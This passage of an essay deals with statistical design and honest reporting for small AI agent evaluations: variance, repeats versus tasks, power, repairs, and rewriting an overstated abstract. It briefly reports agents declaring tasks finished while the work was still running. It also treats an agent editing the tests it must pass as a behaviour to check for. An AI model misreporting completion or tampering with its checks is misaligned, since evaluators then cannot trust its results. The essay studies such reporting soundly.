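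Pilditch gives an example in which the choice of prior barely affects the estimates. The paper pools nine comparisons to check whether stopping evaluations early biases their scores, then refits the model under four sets of priors, some wider and some narrower. The estimates changed by less than 0.0001. Each comparison had between 54 and 200 paired items, so its standard error came from the data rather than a prior.

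Luettgau and colleagues also recommend simulating results from the priors alone, before fitting, to check whether they look realistic. A prior is bad if it often produces runs of 500 tool calls on short coding tasks, for example. This check can catch absurd priors, but both priors in the swapped example would pass it.

Five tasks are sometimes enough for a hierarchical model if each cell has repeated observations. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) used five tasks to compare people who had a language model with people who had the Internet, and pooled the effects across tasks. Many people attempted the same tasks under the same condition, so the data contained direct evidence of how much results vary within a cell.

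A prior can also borrow data from other agents. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) uses earlier agents' results to predict a new agent's ability on SWE-bench Verified from its language model and harness. Before the new agent attempts any tasks, the prediction is about as accurate as an estimate from 10 randomly chosen tasks. By roughly 40 tasks, the agent's own results largely determine the estimate. In a five-task study, such a prior would count for about twice as much as the agent's own results, and readers should know that before taking the estimate as a finding about the new agent.

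## How many trials and tasks a variance estimate needs

Running every cell a second time would let the experimenter measure the run-to-run variance instead of assuming it. In the invented study, that would take ten more runs.

Two runs of the same cell differ only by noise, and half their squared difference estimates the noise variance. If the agent took 18 calls on task 3 under A in one run and 14 in the other, the cell's estimate would be 4²/2 = 8. An estimate from one cell is very unreliable, so the analyst averages the estimates from all ten cells. Each trial after the first adds one degree of freedom per cell, so ten cells with K trials each provide 10(K − 1) degrees of freedom.

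The degrees of freedom determine how far the true standard deviation could be from the estimate. For normally distributed data, the chi-squared distribution gives these 95% ranges, by a method set out in statistics notes from the University of Sheffield:

| Trials per cell | Total runs | Degrees of freedom for run noise | True standard deviation of run noise, as a multiple of the estimate | Degrees of freedom for interaction |
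|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | no estimate | 4, mixed with noise |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 0.70 to 1.76 | 4 |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 0.77 to 1.44 | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | 40 | 0.82 to 1.28 | 4 |

Adding a second trial per cell makes the biggest difference. If it gave an estimated standard deviation of 2.4 tool calls, the true value would probably be between 1.7 and 4.2. The original ten runs gave only an upper limit of 6.9.

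More trials never add degrees of freedom for the interaction, because five tasks give only five differences between A and B. Even if we knew those five differences exactly from unlimited trials, the true spread of B's effect across tasks could be anywhere from 0.60 to 2.87 times the estimate. Thirty tasks would narrow that range to 0.80–1.34 times the estimate.

Suppose that, with two trials per cell, the run-to-run variance were 5.75 and the variance of the five average differences were 11.5. Noise would account for 2 × 5.75/2 = 5.75 of the 11.5, leaving 5.75 for interaction. The observed variance would then be twice what noise predicts, but noise alone would produce a ratio at least that large in 17% of studies. The experimenter would have a rough estimate of the run-to-run noise but still couldn't tell whether B's effect differs between tasks.

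The ranges in the table don't apply to pass/fail results. Two pass/fail runs of the same cell disagree with a probability of twice the run-to-run variance. If the experimenter repeats all ten cells once and every pair agrees, the average variance could still be as high as 0.13 (the 95% upper confidence bound), which would give the pass rate over five tasks a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. The median standard deviation in the published coding results was 15 points, so ten agreements out of ten can't rule out an ordinary amount of noise.

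### More runs or more tasks

The standard error of the difference between conditions depends on both the number of tasks, J, and the number of trials per cell, K. The formula follows in four steps:

1. On each task, subtract the average of the A runs from the average of the B runs. The difficulty of the task cancels.
2. Averaging K runs divides their noise variance by K. The difference contains two such averages, so its noise variance is 2σ²(run)/K.
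3. B's true effect also varies from task to task, with variance σ²(interaction). On a randomly chosen task, the difference therefore has variance σ²(interaction) + 2σ²(run)/K.
4. The overall estimate is the mean of J independent differences, which divides the variance by J:

Var(difference) = σ²(interaction)/J + 2σ²(run)/(JK)

Miller gives the same formula, with a separate noise variance for each condition.

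To use it, an experimenter must assume values for the two variances. The examples below use 0.15 for the run-to-run variance of a pass/fail result, somewhat more than the 0.11 implied by the median coding result, because people tend to pick tasks with uncertain outcomes. The examples use 0.05 for the interaction variance, which is a guess. It would be about right if B added 50 points to the success rate on slightly more than a quarter of tasks and had no effect on the rest.

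| Tasks × trials per cell | Total runs | Standard error for tasks like these | Standard error for the tasks used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 1 | 10 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 5 × 2 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 10 × 1 | 20 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 5 × 6 | 60 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 15 × 2 | 60 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 30 × 1 | 60 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 5 × unlimited | unlimited | 0.10 | 0 |

Only the total number of runs matters when a claim is limited to the tasks used. If the claim extends to similar tasks, the number of tasks matters too, and sixty runs are better divided among thirty tasks than five. With five tasks and a between-task variance of 0.05, the standard error can't fall below √(0.05/5) = 0.10, however many trials are run on each task.

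Doubling a ten-run study by adding five new tasks gives almost the same standard error as rerunning the original five (0.19 versus 0.20), but only rerunning also measures run-to-run noise.

Repeats help a comparison much more than they help a single score. Zhou and colleagues calculated that unlimited repetition could narrow the interval around one model's score on new programming problems by at most 14% for the median model and 23% for the noisiest. With the variances assumed here, it would narrow the interval for the difference between A and B by 62%. Most of the variance in a single score comes from differences in task difficulty, which repeats can't reduce. A paired comparison removes those differences, so noise makes up a larger share of the remaining variance. Agents may also be noisier than the models in Zhou's study, which had no tools.

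Besides adding tasks and repeats, a study can vary the wording of its prompts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) divides a budget for MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, among new questions, new prompt wordings and repeats. Questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so its plan uses all the available questions before adding new wordings. In an experiment that tests one extra line of instructions, a second wording of B may be more useful than a second run of the first wording if the claim is about telling agents to test their work, rather than about one particular sentence.

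### When a new task costs more than a new run

The comparison of sixty-run designs leaves out the time it takes to write new tasks. That is reasonable when a large benchmark already exists, but someone who writes tasks by hand may spend a day on each.

Suppose each task costs c(task) to build and each run costs c(run). A study with J tasks then costs J × [c(task) + 2K × c(run)]. For a fixed budget, the best K is the one that minimises the product of this cost and the variance. J cancels, leaving

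[σ²(interaction) + 2σ²(run)/K] × [c(task) + 2K × c(run)]

After multiplying out, only two terms depend on K. One, 2K × σ²(interaction) × c(run), grows with K, and the other, 2σ²(run) × c(task)/K, shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

K = √(σ²(run) × c(task) / (σ²(interaction) × c(run)))

Zhou and colleagues derive the same rule for a single score. Clinical trial designers also use it to decide how many patients each therapist should treat when recruiting therapists is expensive. *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials* gives the formula.

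With the assumed variances, the best number of trials per cell, K, is the square root of three times the ratio of the cost of building a task to the cost of a run. If a task takes a day to build, at $600, and a run costs $5, the best K is about 19. If a run costs $2,600, like the very large programming task that Epoch AI described, the formula gives 0.8, so one trial per cell is best. An experimenter who spent a week building five tasks and then ran each cell once for $5 probably ran too few trials.

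K, the number of runs per task, only needs to be roughly right. When a task costs as much as 12 runs, the best K is 6. For the same money, using 3 or 12 makes the standard error only 6% larger, but using 1 makes it 43% larger. Zhou and colleagues also found that the exact number matters little. Five runs per problem would widen their intervals by only 1.3% if the best number were 16.

### How many tasks it takes to detect a difference

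Miller also gives a formula for the number of tasks needed to detect a true difference δ with 80% power at the 5% significance level:

J = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [σ²(interaction) + 2σ²(run)/K] / δ²

Detecting a difference of 20 points with one trial per cell requires 7.85 × 0.35/0.04, or about 69 tasks and 138 runs. Two trials per cell would require 40 tasks and 160 runs, and six would require 20 tasks and 240 runs. Even with unlimited trials, the formula gives a minimum of 10 tasks. The true numbers are slightly higher when J is small, because using 1.96 treats the standard error as known.

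The number of tasks needed depends heavily on the assumed variances. Using the median noise from the coding results reduces it from 69 to 54. If every task had a success rate of 0.4 under A and 0.6 under B, it would rise to 95. Smaller effects require far more tasks because δ is squared, so a 10-point difference would take about 275.

The formula can also be solved for the smallest difference that a study can reliably detect. With five tasks, that difference is 74 points for one trial per cell and still 28 points for unlimited trials. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, notes that such a calculation may lead researchers to conclude that an evaluation with few questions isn't worth running on a particular pair of models.

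A claim about only the five fixed tasks needs a feasible number of trials, because the interaction then adds nothing to the variance of the estimated difference. Twelve trials per cell, or 120 runs, would be enough to detect an average difference of 20 points. Three trials per cell would be enough to detect a difference of 40 points, the size observed in the invented study, if it is real.

In Miller's example, detecting a difference of 3 points requires 969 questions, but the calculation uses the wrong variance. If two sets of scores each have a variance of 1/12 and their correlation is 0.5, their differences have a variance of 1/12, not the 1/9 in the paper. The corrected number is 727 questions, which is still far more than five tasks.

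### Why the published recommendations differ

Recommended numbers of repeats range from two to more than a hundred, mostly because they answer different questions.

| Source | Recommended repeats | What they are for |
|---|---|---|
| Miller | Until noise is small next to the differences between questions | A precise average over new questions |
| Zhou and colleagues | 2 or 3 | A first estimate of the variances |
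| Wiedmann and colleagues | About 5 | Telling many configurations apart on one task |
| Mustahsan and colleagues | 8 to 16, or at least 32 on hard tasks | An ICC that stops changing |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | 9 to detect 2 points, 36 to detect 1 | Comparing two agents on 500 fixed tasks |
| *Identical Runs, Different Results* | 21 for a model upgrade, 39 to 113 for different agents | Comparing two versions on a single task |

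Miller's rule doesn't set a fixed number of runs per question because the number depends on how the variance between runs of the same question compares with the variance in success rates between questions. For an agent whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, running each question twice instead of once reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and running each four times reduces it by half. No number of runs could reduce it by more than two-thirds.

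Zhou and colleagues want repeated runs mainly to separate noise variance from the variance between problems. This requires at least two runs, but two give an imprecise estimate. With two runs on about 50 problems, the estimated ratio of noise to problem differences had an average error of at least 0.25, when the typical ratio was only 0.34. They therefore recommend two or three runs as a pilot.

The "about five" from Wiedmann and colleagues comes from the Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists use to work out how long a test should be. If a single run has an intraclass correlation of ICC, the average of n runs has a reliability of

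n × ICC / [1 + (n − 1) × ICC]

Reliability here means the share of the variance in those averages that reflects real differences between configurations. With the ICC of 0.461 for genuine attempts, five runs give a reliability of 2.305/2.844 = 0.81, just above the usual target of 0.8. With all completed runs counted, the ICC is 0.394 and reaching the target takes 6.2 runs. For genuine attempts, the number of runs needed ranges from 4.1 to 54 across the four tasks.

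The arithmetic is correct, but many configurations in that study differed far more than A and B do, so five is not a general rule for comparing A with B. The instruction to verify answers had an effect of about a tenth of the run-to-run standard deviation. Detecting an effect that small with 80% power would take about 1,570 runs of each condition on one task.

Mustahsan and colleagues chose their trial counts by adding trials until the ICC stopped falling. Most of that fall comes from leftover run noise that a correction removes, so it is a poor reason to run 32 trials. Precision could be a better reason, but it depends mainly on the number of tasks. Even with unlimited runs of five tasks, an estimated ICC of 0.5 would have a 95% interval of 0.26 to 0.89, assuming normally distributed scores. Estimating the ICC to within 0.06, as they recommend, would take about 140 tasks.

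In Bjarnason and colleagues' power analysis, a "run" is a full round of 500 tasks. The analysis assumes a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, so detecting a 2-point difference between two agents takes 2 × 7.85 × 1.5²/2² = 8.8 runs per agent. Rounded up to nine, that is 9,000 individual attempts across both agents. A run of five similar tasks has a standard deviation of about 15 points, ten times as large, so nine runs of five tasks per agent can detect a difference of about 20 points. Nine runs is close to the twelve trials per cell calculated above, which assumed noisier tasks.

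In their analysis, one round per agent is also enough to detect a difference of 10 points, because 500 tasks average out most of the noise and ten earlier rounds had measured the rest. A new five-task study has neither the large task set nor the earlier rounds, so this result does not justify running each agent only once on each task.

### Repairs for a finished study

An experimenter who has already run the ten cells can improve the study without starting again. The cheapest useful addition depends on the claim.

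#### Repeat a random subset of cells

Each repeated cell adds one degree of freedom for estimating noise. Four extra runs in randomly chosen cells would measure the noise in tool calls about as precisely as the five tasks measure the spread of the differences. The estimate would be rough, but it would come from the experimenter's own agent and tasks.

Four repeats give much less information about passes and failures. If the agent passed every task half the time, all four repeated cells would match the original results with probability 1/16, or 6.25%, so four matches can't rule out even the largest possible noise at the 5% level. A single mismatch would prove that repeating a cell can change its result.

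Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, study this kind of partial replication on a larger scale. They note that estimating a score and showing that the estimate is precise can require different observations. Their design runs each of 880 coding problems once and a random 220 of them a second time. The interval is narrower when fewer of these pairs of runs disagree. For 15 of 16 model configurations, it was narrower on average than the interval from 1,100 runs drawn at random from all planned runs, with a median reduction of 31%.

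The method did badly on recorded agent runs, where its main interval was narrower in only 6 of 144 comparisons. It also needs many tasks. If an experimenter planned five runs of each of five tasks, carried out two of each, and found that every pair agreed, the interval Cheng and colleagues use in their proofs would still extend 0.65 on either side of the pass rate. With five tasks, a few random repeats can help check the noise, but they can't certify the result.

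#### Repeat the cells that carry the conclusion

Since the pass rate rose only because of tasks 2 and 3, the experimenter could rerun just those two under both conditions. If B makes no difference, the chance that a task again fails under A and passes under B is at most 1/4, so the chance that both tasks do is at most 1/16. The chance that both do so in two repeats, which take eight new runs, is at most 1/256. That result would be good evidence that B helps on at least one of these two tasks.

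This calculation must leave out the original runs, because the experimenter used their results to choose which tasks to repeat. Cheng and colleagues warn that their guarantee doesn't automatically cover repeats chosen after seeing outcomes. The new runs should alternate between A and B.

Rerunning only the failures biases the estimated pass rate upward. Suppose an agent passes a task half the time, and the experimenter keeps a pass but averages a failure with a second attempt. The expected score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, although the true rate is 0.5. Doing this under both conditions doesn't reliably cancel the bias, because the condition with more failures gets more reruns.

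An experimenter who plans two stages from the start can use the later runs where they help most. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) describes a design that first runs every task the same number of times, then gives more runs to tasks whose results varied. The first stage can count towards the final score without bias if the experimenter fixes each stage's weight in advance.

#### Add a sixth task

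A sixth task needs only two runs, plus the work of finding or building it. It helps most with the tool calls, where a sixth increase would lower the sign test's two-sided p-value to 0.031. Adding the task after seeing the first five results doesn't invalidate that figure, because five tasks could never have given a p-value below 0.05. But the experimenter has to stop at six, because adding more tasks until the result becomes significant would raise the probability of a false positive.

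A sixth task would reduce the standard error of the pass rate for tasks like these only from 0.26 to 0.24, and it would leave run-to-run noise unmeasured. It should also be chosen by the same rule as the first five.

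## How to report results whose uncertainty was not measured

An experimenter who can't add a sixth task or repeat any runs still has to write up the original ten. Much of that work is choosing a tense, because writing "passes" instead of "passed" extends the claim from the runs that took place to future ones.

### Six kinds of claim

Suppose the transcripts of the invented study show that the agent never edited the tests it had to pass, and that on tasks 2 and 3 under B it found a bug by testing and fixed it. For each kind of claim, the table gives wording that the ten runs support and wording that is too strong.

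| Kind of claim | Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| It happened | The agent passed task 2 under B. | The agent reliably solves task 2 under B. |
| How often, on these tasks | Under B, the agent passed four of five tasks, in one run each. | Under B, the agent's success rate on these tasks is 80%. |
| B beat A on these tasks | The agent passed two more tasks under B, a gap that chance could easily produce. | B improves the agent's chances on these tasks. |
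| B beats A in general | The agent made more tool calls under B on all five tasks, and probably would on other tasks where it can run tests. | B doubles the pass rate. |
| It does not happen | The agent edited the tests in none of the ten runs. | The agent doesn't edit tests. |
| Why it happened | On task 2 under B, the agent wrote a test, saw it fail and fixed the bug. | B works because the agent catches its own bugs. |

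With one run per task, an agent's 80% success rate may be partly luck. In *CogArena*, Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had four models take ten psychology experiments in a web browser, ten times each, and checked every session for patterns of behaviour that people reliably show. Of 139 combinations of model and pattern, 60 passed the check in some sessions and failed it in others. Anyone who reported from a single session that a model did or didn't show a pattern could have been wrong about any of those 60.

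The claim "The agent doesn't edit tests" goes furthest beyond the data. Even if the agent's average rate of editing tests across the ten cells were 31%, ten runs with no test edits could still happen 2.5% of the time, so the usual two-sided 95% interval extends to 31%. The write-up can give this upper limit next to the count.

Explanations drawn from a transcript are easy to overstate because a sequence of events can look like cause and effect. In the transcript of task 2 under B, a test exposed the bug, but the transcript can't establish that the agent wrote the test because of the added line. The agent might sometimes write one without being told to, and the single run under A is weak evidence that it wouldn't.

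### An unmeasured variance isn't a small one

When each cell has only one run, the results table should have the words "not estimated, one run per cell" where the run-to-run standard deviation would go. A bare "0.80" could come from one run per task or from a hundred runs that barely differed, so readers could mistake a limit of the study's design for evidence that the agent is consistent. Some software makes this mistake more likely by printing a standard error of zero.

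"No effect was found" means that a test didn't rule out chance, which is the usual outcome when a study is small. For the pass rates, the interval for these five tasks runs from a loss of 30 points to a gain of 87, so the data are compatible with B being harmful, useless or extremely helpful. In *Addressing significant inequity*, Pickering, Pilbrow and colleagues (2026) warn medical researchers that when subgroups are small, they risk both claiming a difference that doesn't exist and denying one that does.

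Hsu and Lu (2026), in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, took precautions against the second mistake. Before the first paid run, they wrote down a rule that nobody could interpret an interval containing zero as evidence of no effect. They gave four models 18 customer-service tasks, three times each, in several settings. In one, the agent had all the tools itself. In another, it had to work through a single helper, and in a third, through six participants with different powers, without knowing who could do what.

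In the two simpler settings, none of the six pairs of models differed significantly. Hsu and Lu call this "a bound, not an absence", because their design could detect only differences of about 20 points or more. That wording is slightly too strong, because at the conventional 80% power a study misses a true difference of that size one time in five. The confidence interval is a better guide to how large the difference might be.

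Missing results cause a similar confusion. Many of the sessions that Fernandez and colleagues ran ended too early to test a given pattern. They left untested patterns out of a session's score, since counting them as zero would treat a missing measurement as an absent effect. They also published two averages for each of the four models. A Qwen model scored 26.4 out of 100 over all its sessions, the lowest of the four, and 48.3 over the 41 sessions with enough data, which put it third. The first average is useful to someone who wants to use the model, because they care that it often stops early, and the second is useful to someone studying what it does when it continues.

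### What the write-up should contain

Ten runs are few enough to print in full, so there is little excuse for leaving anything out. A reader who wants to check the conclusions needs the following:

- Counts instead of percentages. "4 of 5" reminds the reader that each task is worth 20 points.
- The result of every cell. Totals of 2 and 4 would look the same if B had gained three tasks and lost one.
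- How the experimenter chose the tasks, and any tasks they tried and then dropped.
- The estimand, in a phrase such as "these five tasks" or "tasks like these".
- The number of trials per cell, in the abstract as well as the methods section.
- Every run that crashed, timed out or had to be repeated, with the rule for scoring it.
- All the measures the experimenter looked at, including those that showed nothing.
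- The order and dates of the runs, and the exact version of the model. Hsu and Lu report that one of their four models had no dated version they could name, so the provider could change it without anyone being able to tell.
- The transcripts.

The rule for crashed runs can determine the result. In the invented study, a single rerun could turn a gap of two tasks into a gap of one or three. It is reasonable to rerun a cell and report the rerun if the server failed, but a run in which the agent gave up is a failure. The causes aren't always obvious from a log that only records an incomplete run, so someone has to check what happened. Fernandez and colleagues found that in 233 of their 400 sessions, the agent had failed at least one check of whether it completed the experiment properly. Only 31 of those sessions had reached the time or step limit, and in 191 the agent had declared the task finished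 while the experiment was still running. Dropping those sessions would favor a model that abandons the tasks it does badly on.

Hsu and Lu also show how to disclose a repair. After their first batch of runs, they found that eight of the 18 task descriptions didn't match the originals. They corrected the descriptions, reran all 384 affected trials, and kept the old data separate. They acknowledge that they made these corrections after the first batch, so they can't claim to have made them without access to the results. They call their main analysis "pre-specified" rather than "pre-registered" because they had written the plan down but not deposited it anywhere outsiders could verify its date.

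A person with five tasks could report in a few lines how many runs they made and how many they kept. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the study had ten runs or had fourteen and kept ten.

### A misleading abstract, rewritten

Suppose the experimenter took the five tasks from one developer's old bugs because they came with automated tests. An abstract for the study might say:

> Asking a coding agent to test its work doubles its success rate. Across a diverse set of coding tasks, adding one line of instructions raised the pass rate from 40% to 80% by making the agent catch its own bugs. The line never made a result worse, and the remaining failure is due to the limits of current models. Tool use also rose significantly (+36%, p = 0.004), which confirms the effect is robust.

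Every number in it is correct. A sound version would be:

> A coding agent attempted each of five tasks twice, once with plain instructions (A) and once with an added line telling it to test its work before submitting (B). The tasks are old bugs from one developer's projects that already had automated tests. The agent passed tasks 1 and 4 under A, and tasks 1 to 4 under B. With one run per task and condition, the variation between identical runs is unknown, and a gap of two tasks could easily be due to chance. The agent made more tool calls under B on every task (4 to 13 more, 9 on average). On tasks 2 and 3 under B, it found a bug by testing and fixed it. The study does not show whether the added line raises the success rate on these tasks or others. The full results and transcripts are in the appendix.

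The revision had to drop "doubles" because the word is a claim about future runs. It also had to replace the percentages with task numbers, which take up no more space and show which results changed.

The new version replaces "a diverse set of coding tasks" with the number of tasks and where they came from. Five bugs from one developer may not be diverse, and readers can judge that once they know the source.

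The revised abstract replaces "by making the agent catch its own bugs" with a description of two runs. That description is still the most interesting sentence in the abstract because it suggests what to look for in a larger study.

The claim that B never made a result worse rests on only two tasks, because the agent passed only tasks 1 and 4 under A and the other results could not get worse. Even if the added line had cut the agent's chance of passing each of those two tasks from certainty to one half, the agent would still have passed both a quarter of the time.

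The remark about the limits of current models rests on two failures at task 5, which may only reflect a broken scorer.

The new version gives the range of the differences instead of the p-value of 0.004, which depends on the differences being normally distributed. The worst part of the original sentence is the word "confirms", because the number of tool calls can't support the claim about passes. An agent that runs more tests makes more calls whether or not it solves more tasks.

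The most important addition is the sentence stating that each task was run once per condition. It belongs in the abstract because many readers won't read the methods section.

### Whether to print an interval

The sound abstract contains no confidence interval, and people who care about honest reporting disagree about whether the paper should have one.

One reason to print an interval is that readers who see bare averages, such as 0.4 and 0.8, will probably treat both as exact. An interval from 0.28 to 0.99 around the 0.8 shows them how uncertain it is. Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (2026) objects that benchmark results often appear as bare averages and that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers included any statistical test.

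Arawjo also objects to the error bars that AI companies do print, which usually extend one standard error each way. Readers tend to assume such a bar almost certainly contains the true value, but it does so only about 68% of the time in large samples and 63% of the time with five normally distributed results. For condition B, this bar would run from 0.62 to 0.98 and appear to rule out A's 0.4, which is well inside B's exact 95% interval.

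Supporters of intervals can add that even a study with one trial per cell contains some information about variance, and that omitting the interval discards it. If the paper states the assumptions next to the interval, readers who reject them can ignore the interval.

The machine-learning researcher Ben Recht makes the opposing case in *Standard error of what now* (2025). He asks what error bars would add to a mathematics benchmark with 15 questions. He argues that it is interesting if a machine can solve even one of these problems, and with so few, his advice is "Just look at the answers!" He is right about claims that something happened. A pass on a very hard problem needs no standard error if a transcript shows that the agent didn't cheat. But his advice doesn't help with a comparison between A and B, where nobody doubts that the agent can pass such tasks and the question is how often.

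A better argument for reporting raw data is that the tasks were hand-picked. A 95% interval for "tasks like these" describes what would happen over many random samples of tasks, and the experimenter never drew one. Printing 0.28 to 0.99 implies that the uncertainty was measured, but the calculation leaves out the largest part of it, which comes from how the tasks were chosen. *Survey Statistics*, a post on Gelman's blog, quotes the *New York Times* as giving no margin of sampling error for some of its voter estimates for a similar reason, "because they are not based on a sample of the population". The post adds that one analysis of election polls that do report a margin found the total error to be about twice as large.

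The argument from hand-picked tasks is sound only for intervals about a wider set of tasks. The interval of −0.30 to 0.87 for the difference in pass rates is about these five tasks alone. It assumes only that the runs are independent, so the way the experimenter chose the tasks doesn't affect its validity. A paper can therefore print all ten results and this interval, state the independence assumption, and leave out intervals for tasks in general unless it can also state the rule used to sample the tasks. The interval for tool calls needs stronger assumptions, so a tipping point may serve sceptical readers better.

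Recht objects more broadly that sampling error is the wrong thing to worry about. In *Metascience of pull requests* (2025), he argues that systematic errors matter more and proposes requiring open code, data and models so that readers can try the method themselves. He was replying to Jessica Hullman, who had asked in *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models* (2025) why some researchers dismiss attempts to report uncertainty as "a weird obsession with statistics". Hullman worried that, without some alternative, uncertainty would remain an afterthought.

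Publishing the code is an alternative to reporting an interval when a run costs a few dollars. Anyone who doubts the invented study could rerun it ten times in an afternoon and learn more than they would from an interval. Few readers will do this when a run costs thousands of dollars, and none can if the provider has withdrawn the model. In any case, a paper can include both the code and an interval.

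### Pilots and case studies

Some would go further and present studies like this only as pilots or case studies. Their best argument is that readers forget caveats but remember what kind of study they read. A pilot prepares for a larger study by showing whether the scorer works, how long a run takes and which measures are worth recording, and five tasks are enough for much of that. A case study describes a few runs closely, and ten transcripts are a reasonable number to read closely. Readers would not expect either to establish whether B works, and the experimenter could have calculated before starting that five tasks with one run per condition would reliably detect only very large differences.

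A five-task comparison doesn't qualify as a "Concept & Feasibility" paper at NeurIPS just by being small. The machine-learning conference intends that category for promising ideas whose scope goes beyond what one paper can validate, and it tells reviewers to expect high originality and significance (NeurIPS, 2026).

The label "pilot study" fits the claim about pass rates. It fits less well when the study aimed to show that something can happen, because one verified case is enough to show that. The label also doesn't correct an overstated claim. "Testing instructions double agent success: a pilot study" still presents the doubling as established. An experimenter who uses the pilot's 40-point gap to plan the next study will probably make that study too small, because a gap large enough to attract attention is likely to be an overestimate.

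### Checklists and official guidance

NeurIPS requires authors to attach a checklist to every submission. According to Recht, its question about error bars was a single line in 2021, asking whether authors had reported them, for example across repeated runs with different random seeds. By 2024 it had a paragraph of instructions. Recht thinks these rules are arbitrary and help nobody. Gelman (2025), in *Steering a middle ground between two extreme takes*, agrees that the checklist is far too detailed, but thinks checklists can be useful, depending on what is in them.

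*Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) includes the full 2026 version at the end, with their answers. Authors must state which sources of variation their error bars capture, how they calculated them and what they assumed. They must also say whether a bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error, and avoid symmetric bars that extend to impossible values. The normal interval for condition B would break that last rule because it reaches 1.15.

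The instruction to name the source of variation is the most useful of these for a small agent study, because authors have to understand their design to follow it. For the tool calls, an accurate answer would be "differences between tasks in the effect of B, mixed with variation between runs, which we can't separate".

Still, a study can follow every instruction and mislead readers. Suppose an author with one run per task resamples the runs within each task, as some software does, and reports an interval of 0.8 to 0.8 for condition B. The author can truthfully name the source of variation (repeated runs), the method (a bootstrap) and the assumption (independent runs), and answer "yes", because the instructions don't require more than one run per cell. Answering "no, we ran each task once" would give readers better information. NeurIPS (2022) explicitly allowed such answers and gave computing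 cost as an example of an acceptable reason.

The checklist item on computing resources would also help, because authors should disclose there whether the project used more computing than the reported experiments did, for instance in preliminary or failed runs. For a ten-run study, this could reveal four runs that were left out of the paper.

The US government has newer, voluntary guidance in a draft called AI 800-2, which covers language models and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it in January 2026. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft recommends that evaluators quantify uncertainty with confidence intervals or standard errors, qualify their claims, and avoid generalising beyond what the benchmark was meant to measure.

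Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the draft already separates variation between a model's repeated answers from variation between test items, and that it treats the number of trials per item as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The comment recommends making repeated runs a basic requirement instead. It also asks evaluators to report how much results vary between runs on each task, and never to present a single run as establishing reliable capability.

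That last request is right, and the table of claims above follows it. The requirement to repeat every task is too strict for estimating only the average difference between two conditions over a wide set of tasks, because adding tasks then helps more than repeating them. Repeats are essential when the claim is about consistency, which the Princeton researchers study.

They also support, with good reason, the draft's suggestion that evaluators release transcripts. When they checked transcripts of simulated customer-service work, the most common violation in every model was a wrong charge or refund, which the final scores had not revealed. A small study can release its transcripts as easily as a large one.

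People who run small agent studies will find little other guidance. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover agent evaluations or the interpretation of results. For agents, it refers readers to the NIST draft and other sources.

### Three papers and their own caveats

Authors often state the right limitation near the end of a paper and ignore it near the beginning. Three 2026 papers with few or no repeats differ in how consistent their main claims are with their stated limitations.

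Mehtiyev and Assunção had one run for each of 19 agents on 500 coding tasks. They warn that they may therefore have attributed too many or too few failures to lasting causes. Yet one of their main findings concerns 12 tasks that no agent solved, although each needs only a small fix. They conclude that the agents lack "architectural reasoning", meaning that they fix a bug's symptom in one part of a program when the cause is in another. They add that even the best agents may not overcome this.

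The caveat applies fully to the conclusion that agents can't solve these 12 tasks, which needs repeated runs to support it. If the agents had an average chance of 10% on a task, all 19 could still fail it up to 14% of the time, and with 500 tasks to choose from, some would look unsolvable by luck. On one of the 12, the best agent found the correct fix and then abandoned it, a mistake that another run might avoid. The descriptions of what went wrong in these runs are valuable even without repeats.

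Their comparison of models with harnesses averages over all 500 tasks, so run noise affects it less. Changing the model within one harness moved the success rate by as much as 51.5 points, far more than chance could explain. They also report that the gap between harnesses shrank from 19.4 points to 3.8 and then 0.9 over three generations of Claude models. The drop from 3.8 to 0.9 could be noise, since the difference between two single rounds of 500 tasks typically has a standard deviation of 1 to 2.5 points. A bigger problem is that the 0.9 figure is for a different pair of harnesses from the other two. In their results for the middle generation, a third harness beat the weakest by 10.2 points.

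Mehtiyev and Assunção say that they can't measure run-to-run variance, but their data put an upper bound on it. Two agents disagree on a task with probability v₁ + v₂ + (p₁ − p₂)², where v₁ and v₂ are their run-to-run variances and p₁ and p₂ are their chances of success. Two agents that used Claude Opus 4.5 in different harnesses disagreed on 7% of tasks. If their runs were independent, their average variance was at most about 0.035, so the standard deviation of a pass rate over five such tasks would be at most about 8 percentage points.

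Hsu and Lu are much more careful. Their planned comparison was between the setting with one helper and the one with six participants. Success fell by 63 and 30 points for the two older models and by 11 points for each of the two newer ones, whose intervals of roughly ±20 points included zero. In the abstract, they report that only two of the four intervals excluded zero. They also write that the harder setting "reduced success for every model", which is true of the observed scores but sounds like a causal claim about all four.

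The title goes further, claiming that the setting changes which models a benchmark can tell apart. Hsu and Lu noticed that pattern only after seeing the data. They label it exploratory throughout, correct for multiple comparisons, and acknowledge that every significant result involves the oldest model, so anyone who reads past the title will not be misled. They also say that their 18 tasks are not a random sample and cannot be used to estimate anything about the benchmark they came from, which is more than most papers with hundreds of tasks admit.

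Fernandez and colleagues ran their four main models ten times per task, but ran a fifth, stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only once. They report its result separately and leave it out of the abstract. It scored 0.656 for human-like behaviour patterns, compared with 0.490 for the other four. They call this a sign that a stronger model can do better, "not an estimate of how much better".

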